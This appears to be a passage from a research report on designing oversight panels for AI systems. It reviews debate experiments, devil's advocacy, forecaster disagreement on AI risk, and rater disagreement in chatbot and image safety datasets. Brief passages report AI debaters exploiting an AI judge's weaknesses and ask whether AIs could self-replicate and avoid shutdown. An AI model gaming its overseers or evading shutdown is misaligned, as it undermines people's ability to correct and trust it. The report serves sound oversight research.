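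Boudreau and McCubbins had no condition in which one neutral expert reported the answer. So their results show that people can learn from opponents, one of whom wants to deceive them, but not that opponents are better than an honest adviser.

### What the contest costs

Opposed parties spend money to beat each other, and some of that spending gives the judge no information. A more recent laboratory game measured this. One player chose whether to take care, as a surgeon might, and carelessness made harm to the other player more likely. After any harm, the two could settle. If they didn't, each spent money on a trial, and the higher total won. The game represented an investigating judge as a head start for whichever party was in the right, and the head start was larger in the more inquisitorial version.

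The theory behind the game predicts that if the damages are $100 and the judge does not investigate, the two sides will spend a combined $100 on average and the party in the right will win only half the time. If that party has a head start worth $40, expected spending falls to $60 and it wins 58% of the time. Real players behaved broadly as predicted. They spent less under the inquisitorial system, and careful defendants won more often. Players also settled less often, and potential defendants took more care, though the effect on care was not always statistically significant.

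The game's design largely determined the finding on accuracy, because the head start always went to the right party. A real neutral reviewer with a blind spot would sometimes give it to the wrong one. Spending in the game also helped a party win directly, while a real challenger might spend its budget on tests that reveal something new. The finding on spending is still a fair warning about a contest between a rich company and a small advocacy group. In such a contest, a developer that wanted to avoid an expensive hearing might settle by fixing a fault early, but it might also pay the challenger to keep quiet, so a panel would need to see the terms of any settlement.

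### People judging between AI debaters

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed using opposed advocates to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge picks an answer. Irving and colleagues hoped that defending a lie against a capable opponent would be harder than exposing it.

Early experiments with debate had mixed results. Short debates did not help people answer questions about a long text. Michael and colleagues (2023) then found that debate worked better than a single AI adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text, and non-experts reached 88% accuracy after reading debates. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models as judges instead of people. When the debaters had no hidden text, judges who read debates did not consistently do better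 than judges who answered the questions directly.

In the experiments with hidden texts, both debaters had read the text, much like the two rivals Milgrom and Roberts described, who know the same facts. A dispute between a developer and an outside challenger is usually closer to the one between Mr. Wrong and an opponent without a clue. The 88% result is therefore weak evidence of how well a panel would do if only one side had seen the test results.

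Judges in the experiments above had little reason to favour either answer beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by contrast, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. In the debate condition, two copies of the AI model GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. In the comparison condition, one copy argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time.

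| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate helped both people with mainstream views and sceptics by about seven points. Among people with mainstream views, debate did 15.2 points better than the single adviser, but about half of that gap arose because the adviser made their judgments worse. Among sceptics, the gap was 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance. When an adviser argued against a judge who had started with the right answer, the judge abandoned it about half the time.

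Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome. A perfect score is 0, and always saying "50%" scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser, which is worse than always saying "50%".

Sceptics started only two to four points less accurate than people with mainstream views, so their general opinions about the pandemic hardly predicted whether they would be right about a particular claim. Everyone judged alone, and researchers would need several verdicts from each group on the same claim to learn whether a mixed panel does better than a one-sided one. But the 448 debate sessions covered 121 claims, an average of fewer than four verdicts per claim.

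AI models also could not simply stand in for the missing panel members. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges the participants' demographic details and beliefs, and these judges were right 78.5% of the time after debates tailored to them, more often than the people were. But these details did not make the AI judges' verdicts more like those of the people they imitated. An AI judge given the details agreed with its human counterpart after 66.1% of debates, compared with 67.9% for one without them.

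The debate experiment by Carro and colleagues offers some practical evidence about what judges should do after a debate. Majority voting worked well, with votes right 62.5% of the time after debate, up from 43.1% before. Discussion didn't improve individual accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% after groups of two to four people talked for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Confidence was a useful sign of accuracy. Of the people who were at least 85% sure after the debate, 75% were right, though this group made up little more than a quarter of the sample. A panel could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to a second review.

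Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they had learned to a related question the debaters had not discussed. Accuracy on that question was 58.4%, about the same as on the debated question, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from guessing. Hearing a debate about one chatbot failure may therefore not make a panel better at judging the next.

In both studies, debate beat a single adviser who was as likely to argue for a falsehood as for the truth. Damaska's complaint about the 1972 experiment also applies here, because neither study tested an impartial reviewer who would investigate, report evidence on both sides and admit doubt. Two opposed advocates are evidently safer than one advocate of unknown reliability, which is a good reason not to rely on a developer's own account. The studies don't show that two opposed advocates are better than a competent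 neutral investigator.

Debaters might also learn to exploit their judges. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training through debate improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters learned tricks that worked on the AI judge. In the same year, Voudouris and colleagues showed that a dishonest debater could win if judges made systematic errors, and argued that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. For example, a debater can win by telling stories if every juror distrusts statistics, but the same tactic would lose some votes on a varied jury.

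Carro and colleagues' study of seven-member AI panels, in which discussion helped only the varied panels, offers some support for this. The researchers gave some judges true beliefs about the topic and others false ones. When all seven were copies of one model, outnumbered judges with true beliefs gave up the right answer during discussion 16.5% of the time, while outnumbered judges with false beliefs adopted it only 8.6% of the time. On the varied panels, outnumbered judges with true beliefs gave it up 11.1% of the time, and those with false beliefs adopted it 27.8% of the time.

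## Real and assigned opposition compared

An organiser with a like-minded panel could simply tell one member to object. That would be easier than finding people who really disagree, and it might be enough. The law students who took sides in a brawl case had no opinion beforehand, yet they searched harder than neutral students when the early facts went against their client. But they were gathering facts for a judge, whereas an objector on a panel has to affect how the other members think, and they may not take the objection seriously if they know it was assigned.

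### Telling someone to object

Management researchers have mostly studied two ways of assigning opposition. In devil's advocacy, part of a group criticises a plan the rest have proposed. In dialectical inquiry, a kind of structured debate, the critics must also build a rival plan on opposite assumptions. Suppose a review team wants to release a chatbot and assumes that nearly all its users will be adults. A devil's advocate would attack that assumption. Under dialectical inquiry, a second team would assume that many users will be teenagers and work out what the company should do.

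In a 1986 laboratory experiment on business strategy, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with discussion aimed at consensus. Both methods produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. However, the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to accept the decision and keener to keep working together. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison with middle managers, and both methods again did better than consensus.

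It is less clear which of the two is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task and got the opposite ranking from the 1986 one. Groups using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory research found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than the "expert" approach, in which people receive a single unchallenged recommendation. The results for dialectical inquiry were less consistent, although Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, later reported that both techniques improved on the expert approach. An AI oversight panel that reads only the developer's safety report resembles the expert approach, so even an assigned critic would probably be an improvement.

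The strategy cases in the 1986 experiment had no answer key, so "better" meant that judges rated the groups' work more highly. A critic who improves the reasoning in a report might still overlook the same failures as everyone else.

### Sincere dissenters and role-players

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether it matters that a dissenter is sincere. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Participants were told that two other people shared their preference for a low award. A third person either agreed too or argued for a high award, in some groups because the experimenter had openly asked that person to play devil's advocate. The researchers had written all the arguments, and the sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical ones. Participants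 then listed their thoughts about the case.

The devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for what they already believed. In a follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) counted and graded the solutions people came up with. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. The sincere dissenter stimulated more and better solutions than any of the devil's advocates.

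The third kind of devil's advocate should worry an organiser most, because that person really held the dissenting view and the official role still seems to have weakened their effect. A company that recruits a well-known critic of its chatbot and then introduces her as "our devil's advocate" may lose some of the benefit of her dissent. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

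Neither experiment measured whether people reached the right answer. More ideas can help a red team find new ways to make a chatbot misbehave, but they may not help a panel decide whether one of its answers broke a rule.

Dissent may also make a group's search for evidence fairer. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members preferred the same option before they met, and in others they disagreed. Some groups also used devil's advocacy. The researchers looked at whether groups asked mainly for information that supported the option they favoured.

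Real disagreement balanced the search more than devil's advocacy did, though devil's advocacy also helped. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report the same ranking in a summary of their experiments with groups of two to seven people. The bias appeared after a group made a preliminary decision, and it was stronger when members were committed to that decision and confident about it. A panel that takes an early vote on whether a chatbot is safe could therefore bias its later search, especially if everyone votes the same way.

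*The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups* (Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2001) came closest to measuring correct decisions. Groups of three chose between candidates for a professorship. The researchers divided the facts so that the best candidate looked best only when members combined what they knew. A panel overseeing an AI would face the same problem if three reviewers each read different logs and the failure was visible only when they combined what they had read. Groups with one dissenter paid more attention to facts that only one member held, but the evidence that they chose better was mixed. Groups in which all three members preferred different candidates did better on both measures.

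The sincere dissenters in all these experiments held different opinions but did not have opposing interests. In this report's terms, their groups were diverse panels, while the groups with a devil's advocate were a mild form of adversarial panel. The results therefore support choosing people who already disagree over giving like-minded people opposing roles, but they provide little evidence about people who stand to gain from opposite verdicts.

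### Experts who lean towards the side that hired them

Working for a side can bias people's judgement in a way that sincere disagreement doesn't. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders from the same case files. They misled some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores.

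The effect was as large as *d* = 0.85, a difference of 0.85 standard deviations between the two sides' average scores. If scores on each side follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports a gap of about three points on the 40-point psychopathy checklist, after the experts had talked with a supposed lawyer for only 15 minutes.

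Individual pairs of experts could be much further apart. In the three cases where the effect was clear, over a quarter of pairs differed by more than six points in the direction that favoured each expert's side, as RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013) reports. Ordinary measurement error should produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time.

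Averaging the scores of two experts, one hired by each side, gives the correct score only if both lean by the same amount in opposite directions. Suppose an offender's correct score is 25. If the prosecution expert gives 26.5 and the defence expert gives 23.5, the average is correct. If only the defence expert leans, and the scores are 25 and 22, the average is 23.5. The experiment compared the two sides with each other and had no experts working for a neutral court, so its results can't show whether one side leaned or both did.

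The gap was smaller on the second risk tool, the Static-99R. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* points out that this tool has more structure and leaves less to judgement. That supports giving detailed criteria to people who rate AI behaviour, particularly if a developer or a challenger is paying them. It also suggests that bias would be worse on a question like "is this answer manipulative?" than on "does this court case exist?"

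Warning people about the bias may not be enough. Murrie and Boccaccini sent the experts their scores afterwards so they could compare themselves with others, but they still didn't seem to recognise the bias in their own work.

Allegiance depends on the evidence. In *Adversarial Allegiance*, McAuliff and Arter asked 100 experts on child witnesses to review a police interview with a five-year-old. The experts' planned testimony favoured the side that had hired them only when the interviewer had asked few leading questions. They were also more willing to testify for whichever side the interview helped. An organiser who lets experts choose which side of an AI case to work for might therefore get two sincere teams, but the side with the weaker case may struggle to recruit.

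### Opponents who agree on a test first

Adversarial collaboration is meant to keep sincere disagreement while limiting bias. Opponents agree in advance on what evidence would count for or against each side, often with a neutral umpire, and then collect it together. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) reports one such project, which tested three rival claims about political ideology and people's willingness to update their beliefs in two studies with 6,181 participants.

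Few people change sides even in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. About 34% said that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. None thought the results had favoured their opponent. But most rated the work as better than their other research, and 27 said they would do it again. No one who had abandoned a project replied, so these figures probably make the method look better than it is.

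The best-documented attempt involving AI followed a forecasting tournament in 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and skilled generalist forecasters argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side changed the other's views much. The Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the tournament, brought together a smaller group in April and May 2023 to find out whether this was because the two sides hadn't engaged closely enough.

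Eleven participants were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Nine of them were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, and two were specialists. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and similar experts who were concerned about this risk. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, recommended many of them. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic worked for 80 hours and the typical concerned participant for 31. They debated online and in about 35 moderated video calls, and had to summarise each other's views.

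Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the median forecasts:

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---:|---:|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first forecast | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, final forecast | 20% | 0.12% |
| By 2030, evaluators find that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking | 88% | 90% |
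| AI causes extinction or other severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had responded to AI, not to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's best arguments well.

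The project was better at identifying where the groups disagreed. Both expected very capable AI this century and thought it could eventually do terrible harm. They differed over how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. A disagreement about evidence underlay these differences. The concerned group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted real demonstrations of danger.

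Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was the question in the table about evaluators. If evaluators found those abilities, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Yet for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. The change is small partly because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%. A higher chance would imply a current estimate above 0.1%.

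A panel ruling on a chatbot's answer has an easier task than people forecasting the year 2100, because it can often test the chatbot the same day. The project's lack of convergence is therefore weak evidence that opponents would fail to agree on whether a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous dieting advice. It is stronger evidence that two months of good discussion won't settle a value-laden or speculative question, and that a panel facing such a question needs a way to decide without agreement.

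Later results have not shown which side was right. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred on four benchmarks, and specialists had given it 24.6%, so both groups underestimated it. Across all subjects, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy was almost unrelated to how much long-term risk they foresaw. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation, so a panel's combined judgement may be useful even if its members don't persuade each other.

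The two kinds of forecaster can also give similar estimates when the question is less extreme. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts gave a 62% chance, and superforecasters a 70% chance, that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The survey used a different panel and a much lower threshold for harm, so it doesn't show that the 2023 opponents have since converged.

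### Recruiting and instructing a review panel

An organiser who wants sincere dissent could have candidates judge a sample of chatbot answers privately, then choose people whose verdicts and reasons differ. Brodbeck and colleagues' results suggest choosing people with several different views rather than adding one dissenter to a united majority. Once the panel meets, the organiser should ask all members for their own judgement and avoid naming an official critic. Members could also request logs and test results before anyone announces a preliminary verdict.

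If all the panel members agree before the discussion starts, the organiser could tell two of them to write the best case for the opposite verdict, including the assumptions it depends on. They would probably prompt less new thinking than a real dissenter, but the panel would at least hear a challenge to the developer's account.

People who score the evidence should work for the panel, not for either party. If possible, they shouldn't know whether the developer or the challenger submitted a test, because Murrie and colleagues created the bias simply by telling experts whose side they were on. The parties can still hire experts to argue for them, provided the panel treats those experts as advocates.

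Before testing, the developer and the challenger could also sign a statement defining what result would count as a failure. They might agree, for example, that the company must withdraw the chatbot if it gives two dangerous answers in 500 conversations with test accounts posing as teenagers. A neutral umpire, recommended by many of the scholars in Isch and colleagues' study, could settle disputes about the design and analyse the results without knowing which version of the chatbot produced them. An agreed test can only look for failures that at least one side has thought of, and a developer has a reason to refuse the most threatening tests. The challenger should therefore keep part of the testing budget for tests the developer hasn't approved.

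## What disagreement between raters of AI output consists of

Recruiting raters whose private verdicts differ helps only if they disagree because they see different things in an answer. Raters who skim every conversation or misunderstand the task will also disagree with the others, and an organiser could easily mistake them for people with a different view of the answer.

A single reply can divide raters for several reasons at once. One user invited a chatbot to look for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user returned. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 61 of 104 American raters called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe, and the rest were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% flagged it, compared with 36% of white raters.

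The history of lynching gives Black Americans an obvious reason to take the reply more seriously. But raters may also have disagreed because some people of every race are stricter than others, or because the instructions didn't make clear whether a chatbot can play along with a sinister remark. A rater might have judged the user's words by mistake instead of the chatbot's, or clicked "safe" without reading. The remedy depends on the cause. If a group sees a danger that others miss, the organiser should recruit from that group. A vague rule needs rewriting, and careless raters need checking or replacing.

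Race mattered a good deal here. If the same rates held for other raters, a majority of three randomly chosen Black raters would flag the reply about 78% of the time, and a majority of three randomly chosen white raters would flag it about 30% of the time. But race was a poor guide to any one person's verdict, even though Homan and colleagues picked this example to show how sharply raters can divide. Guessing that every Black rater flagged the reply and no white rater did would be correct for 32 of these 48 people, while guessing that all 48 flagged it would be correct for 25.

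### The DICES conversations

The reply comes from DICES, the collection of safety ratings with unusually many raters per conversation. Its creators used conversations of up to five turns in which people had deliberately tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Raters read the whole conversation but judged the safety of only the chatbot's last reply. The collection has two parts:

| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
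|---|---:|---:|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters | 173 | 123 |
| Countries | US and India | US |
| Ratings per conversation | 60–70 | 123 |
| Safety questions per conversation | 24 | 16 |
| Raters removed for poor work | 13 | 19 |
| Expert safety labels | No | Yes |

The questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political statements and breaches of company policy. A "yes" to any of them made that rater's overall verdict on the conversation "unsafe". Two raters who agreed on 15 of the 16 questions could therefore give opposite verdicts. Without the 19 unreliable raters, about 60% of the overall verdicts on the smaller set were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

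Carelessness is clearly part of the disagreement. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of 123 raters, about 15%, for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Homan and colleagues add that raters who disagreed with others unusually often also came under suspicion, though someone then inspected their answers by hand. Without that inspection, the check could remove the only rater who noticed a problem.

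Even conscientious raters change their minds. The larger set combines two rounds of rating, four months apart, and 19 people took part in both. Aroyo and colleagues found that 11 of them contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times. Ten contradictions might be trivial, since a typical rater answered around 8,000 questions in a round, but one person had 3,199. An organiser who saw that many disagreements between two raters might have attributed them to a difference in outlook.

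The same study found that raters in the United States answered more like each other than raters in India did, and that women answered more like each other than men did. The difference between men and women was mostly among the Indian raters. The average distance between two raters' answers, where 0 means identical, was 0.031 among American men and 0.029 among American women, compared with 0.085 among Indian men and 0.047 among Indian women. Most of the Indian men's extra disagreement came from one of the two recruitment pools, which supplied only 12 Indian raters, men and women together, so the apparent difference between the sexes may come from a handful of people.

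In-house trust and safety experts, who write the guidelines for raters, also labelled the 350 conversations. In 30% of them, only the experts said "unsafe", and in 4%, only the crowd's majority did. By the company's own standard, the varied crowd's majority vote missed about 105 failures and raised about 14 false alarms, so a diverse panel will not necessarily be more sensitive than experts.

### Single traits and combinations of traits

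Homan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to about 101,000 ratings from 252 people, covering both sets of conversations, to separate the effects of background from those of individual strictness. The model predicts each verdict from the rater's traits, adjusting for how strict that rater is and how often people flag that conversation.

Neither race nor gender alone had a clear effect once the model held the other traits constant, but some combinations did. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to flag a conversation, while East Asian women were less than half as likely as white men to do so. An organiser who filled one place on a panel with "an Asian woman" could get a rater with either tendency.

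The seriousness of a conversation also affected some groups' ratings more than others'. Indigenous raters flagged an estimated 20% of the conversations that experts had called benign and 53% of those they had called extreme, while the rate for white raters rose by 11 percentage points. But only ten of the raters were Indigenous. Homan and colleagues also estimate that Indigenous raters without a college education were about three times as likely as white raters to flag content, but the plausible range runs from 0.8 times to nearly 16 times, so there may be no difference.

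Age had a strong effect, but the paper contradicts itself on the direction. According to the results section, older raters gave fewer "safe" verdicts, but according to the discussion, younger raters flagged more. This evidence is therefore not a sound basis for choosing a panel's age mix.

Adjustments for individual raters and conversations accounted for 58.8% of the variation in verdicts. Adding race, gender, age, education and the round of data collection raised this to 60.4%, and adding combinations of traits did not raise it further. The 1.6-point rise understates the influence of background, because the adjustment for each rater already includes whatever their background contributes to their general strictness. But it suggests that once an organiser has seen how a candidate rates a sample of conversations, knowing the candidate's race or age adds little, which favours testing candidates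 over recruiting by demographic category.

A later study also found only a weak link between raters' backgrounds and their verdicts in DICES. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, tried to predict individual ratings in five datasets, including the smaller DICES set on chatbot safety. The strongest background trait in DICES had a coefficient of 0.56, compared with 1.35 to 2.53 in the other four datasets, which covered toxic comments, offensiveness, politeness and conversations between doctors and patients. This comparison is rough because the datasets use different rating scales. Their model, which sends each rating to specialised sub-models according to the rater's background, predicted ratings of toxic comments more accurately than the alternatives they tested, but a general language model did better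 on DICES.

Xu and colleagues used all 123 raters, including the 19 whose work the DICES team had rejected. Careless answers would blur any real difference between groups. Even so, their finding is consistent with Homan and colleagues' weak results for race and gender alone. Background seems to matter more for particular conversations, such as the one about lynching, than it does on average.

### Images and the DIVE data

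*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether the pattern holds for images. For its dataset, DIVE, the researchers recruited 637 people from 30 groups, combining two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. The raters judged 1,000 pairs, each made up of a prompt, such as "Police brutality", and an image an AI model had generated from it. Each person rated about 50 pairs on a five-point scale for how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought others would find it. The researchers removed people who failed attention checks, which left 31,980 responses.

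Inter-rater reliability was only 0.24. Rastogi and colleagues had deliberately favoured images that divided earlier raters, so that figure isn't typical of AI images.

Women tended to find the images more harmful than men did, and Black raters more harmful than white raters. The gaps were small:

| Comparison | Chance that the first gives the higher score, harm to self | The same, harm to others |
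|---|---:|---:|
| A woman and a man | 55% | 52% |
| A Black and a white rater | 57% | 53% |
| A Gen Z and a Gen X rater | 50.3% | 50.2% |

(With no difference between the groups, each figure would be 50%.)

The gender and race gaps narrowed when people estimated the harm to others. Some of the disagreement is therefore about personal discomfort, and raters seem partly aware that other people may not share it. An organiser who wants to know whether an image breaks a rule should probably ask more than "How harmful do you find this?"

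Rastogi and colleagues also divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone else, so a ratio of 1 means that membership makes no difference. Women scored 1.04 and men 0.98, but Black raters scored 1.12, Black millennials about 1.3 and Black members of Gen Z about 1.4. The narrower groups evidently had something in common that was not visible in the broad categories. But if Black Gen Z raters' agreement with outsiders were 0.24, a ratio of 1.4 would put their internal agreement at only about 0.34, so most of the disagreement would still be between people of the same race and generation.

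To find out whether this would change any verdicts, the researchers simulated panels of five. They repeatedly drew one panel from a chosen group and one from everybody else, then looked for images that the first usually flagged and the second usually passed. Of the 450 images in the bias category, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the other panels passed. White panels passed 17 that the others flagged. Age made little difference for violent or sexual images, though Gen Z panels flagged more bias than older ones.

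These figures are some of the most direct evidence that homogeneous and mixed panels reach different verdicts on AI output, but they don't show which panel was right.

### When the reference changes

The experts in DIVE were "policy raters" trained in safety rules, and they were more lenient than the diverse raters. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) had already reported in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* that the diverse raters called 25% of the images unsafe when most of the experts had called them safe. In DICES, however, the experts were much more likely than the crowd to say "unsafe".

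The two studies asked different questions. DICES raters answered yes or no to a list of possible violations, while DIVE raters scored harm, and the researchers used the higher of each person's two scores. The choice of images also matters. Each DIVE image had been submitted as unsafe, and the researchers gave priority to those on which the submitter and the policy raters disagreed. The set was therefore more likely than usual to include images that most policy raters had passed but other people might flag.

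Rastogi and colleagues say that existing evaluations may have blind spots, especially about bias. That's plausible, but they counted the policy raters' misses by treating the diverse raters' verdicts as correct. If they had treated the policy raters' verdicts as correct instead, the same images would have counted as the diverse raters' false alarms. They also had no information about the policy raters' backgrounds, so the disagreement between the two groups could come from training, background or both.

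Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, show that which raters look good can depend on whose judgments define a violation. They tested whether higher scores from a group went with more serious violations. A rater who used 2, 3 and 4 interchangeably would do badly on this test, even if they could tell a harmful image from a harmless one. Latinx and East Asian groups did worst when the policy raters' labels defined a violation, but Black groups did worst when the scores of all the other diverse raters defined it.

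A company that kept only the most "responsive" raters would therefore drop different people depending on whose view it compared them with. If it used the crowd's view, it would probably drop the Black raters whose verdicts agree least with everyone else's, whom it might have recruited for that reason. Mishra and colleagues warn against using their measure to exclude groups. They suggest looking at the images behind the disagreement and choosing responsive raters from every group.

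### Misread tasks and vague rules

The studies of raters' backgrounds record who disagreed, but they reveal little about what the raters objected to. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to infer this from the verdicts alone. Their tool, called an annotator policy model, is a short set of rules that reproduces one rater's verdicts as closely as possible.

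The researchers used AI models to list features relevant to safety, such as a false claim or a chatbot changing the subject, and to mark which of them each conversation contained. They then fitted rules for each rater of the form "unsafe if this feature and that feature are both present". A conversation counts as safe unless some rule applies. Comparing two people's rules shows where their standards differ.

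As a check, Oesterling and colleagues told one AI rater to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted rules recovered the difference. They then fitted rules to the human raters in the smaller DICES set and compared these rules with those fitted to the expert labels.

Some raters misread the task and flagged conversations because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot's reply was harmless. Others seem to have understood the task but interpreted the standard differently from the experts. They flagged replies that changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user, or that asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had passed such replies, but the policy didn't clearly permit them. The cheerful answer about the lynching tree is a similar case.

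The method can also compare groups of raters. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth was flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Most millennial raters called the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Raters with a college education flagged this as possible medical advice, while those with less education accepted it.

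The disagreement in the flat-Earth case would be hard to attribute to a single cause. A rule that chatbots must correct false claims would probably make the two generations' verdicts more alike, as detailed guidelines did for raters in Röttger and colleagues' experiment with hateful posts, but the generations might still disagree about whether the rule was good. Oesterling and colleagues accept that an ambiguous policy is often hard to distinguish from a difference in values, because resolving the ambiguity depends on somebody's values.

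The study identifies kinds of disagreement but doesn't estimate how much each contributes. It also includes the 19 raters whom the creators of DICES had removed, so misread instructions may look more common than they were among careful raters. The rules describe patterns in raters' verdicts, which may not match the reasons the raters would give.

An organiser could learn more by having the same people rate in stages. Repeating some conversations a few weeks later, without warning, would show how often each person contradicts themselves. The organiser could then clarify the disputed rules, confirm that everyone knew to judge only the chatbot's reply, and ask for new verdicts with reasons. Disagreements that remained after both steps would be much better evidence of a real difference in viewpoint than disagreements in a first round of ratings. No DICES or DIVE study took all these steps.

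### What people disagree about when they choose between answers

Raters who compare two acceptable answers disagree for more ordinary reasons. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two collections of preference data based mainly on real users' requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Leaving out cases where raters had only slight preferences, they favoured different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

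The researchers read samples of these disagreements and judged what had caused them:

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Length of the answers | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
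| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |

(One disagreement can have several causes, and the table omits two that each affected 5% or less.)

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, and that treating it as error is a mistake. They inferred the causes without asking the raters, and agreed only moderately with one another about what those causes were (alphas of 0.68 and 0.62). The broad finding is still believable, because two careful people can easily disagree about whether a question about gold and silver necklaces deserves an answer of 53 words or 356.

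For a panel looking for failures, then, a high rate of disagreement in preference data is weak evidence that raters have different blind spots. Someone who prefers the shorter answer hasn't necessarily noticed anything wrong with the longer one. The rows on mistakes and safety are more relevant, but they account for a minority of cases.

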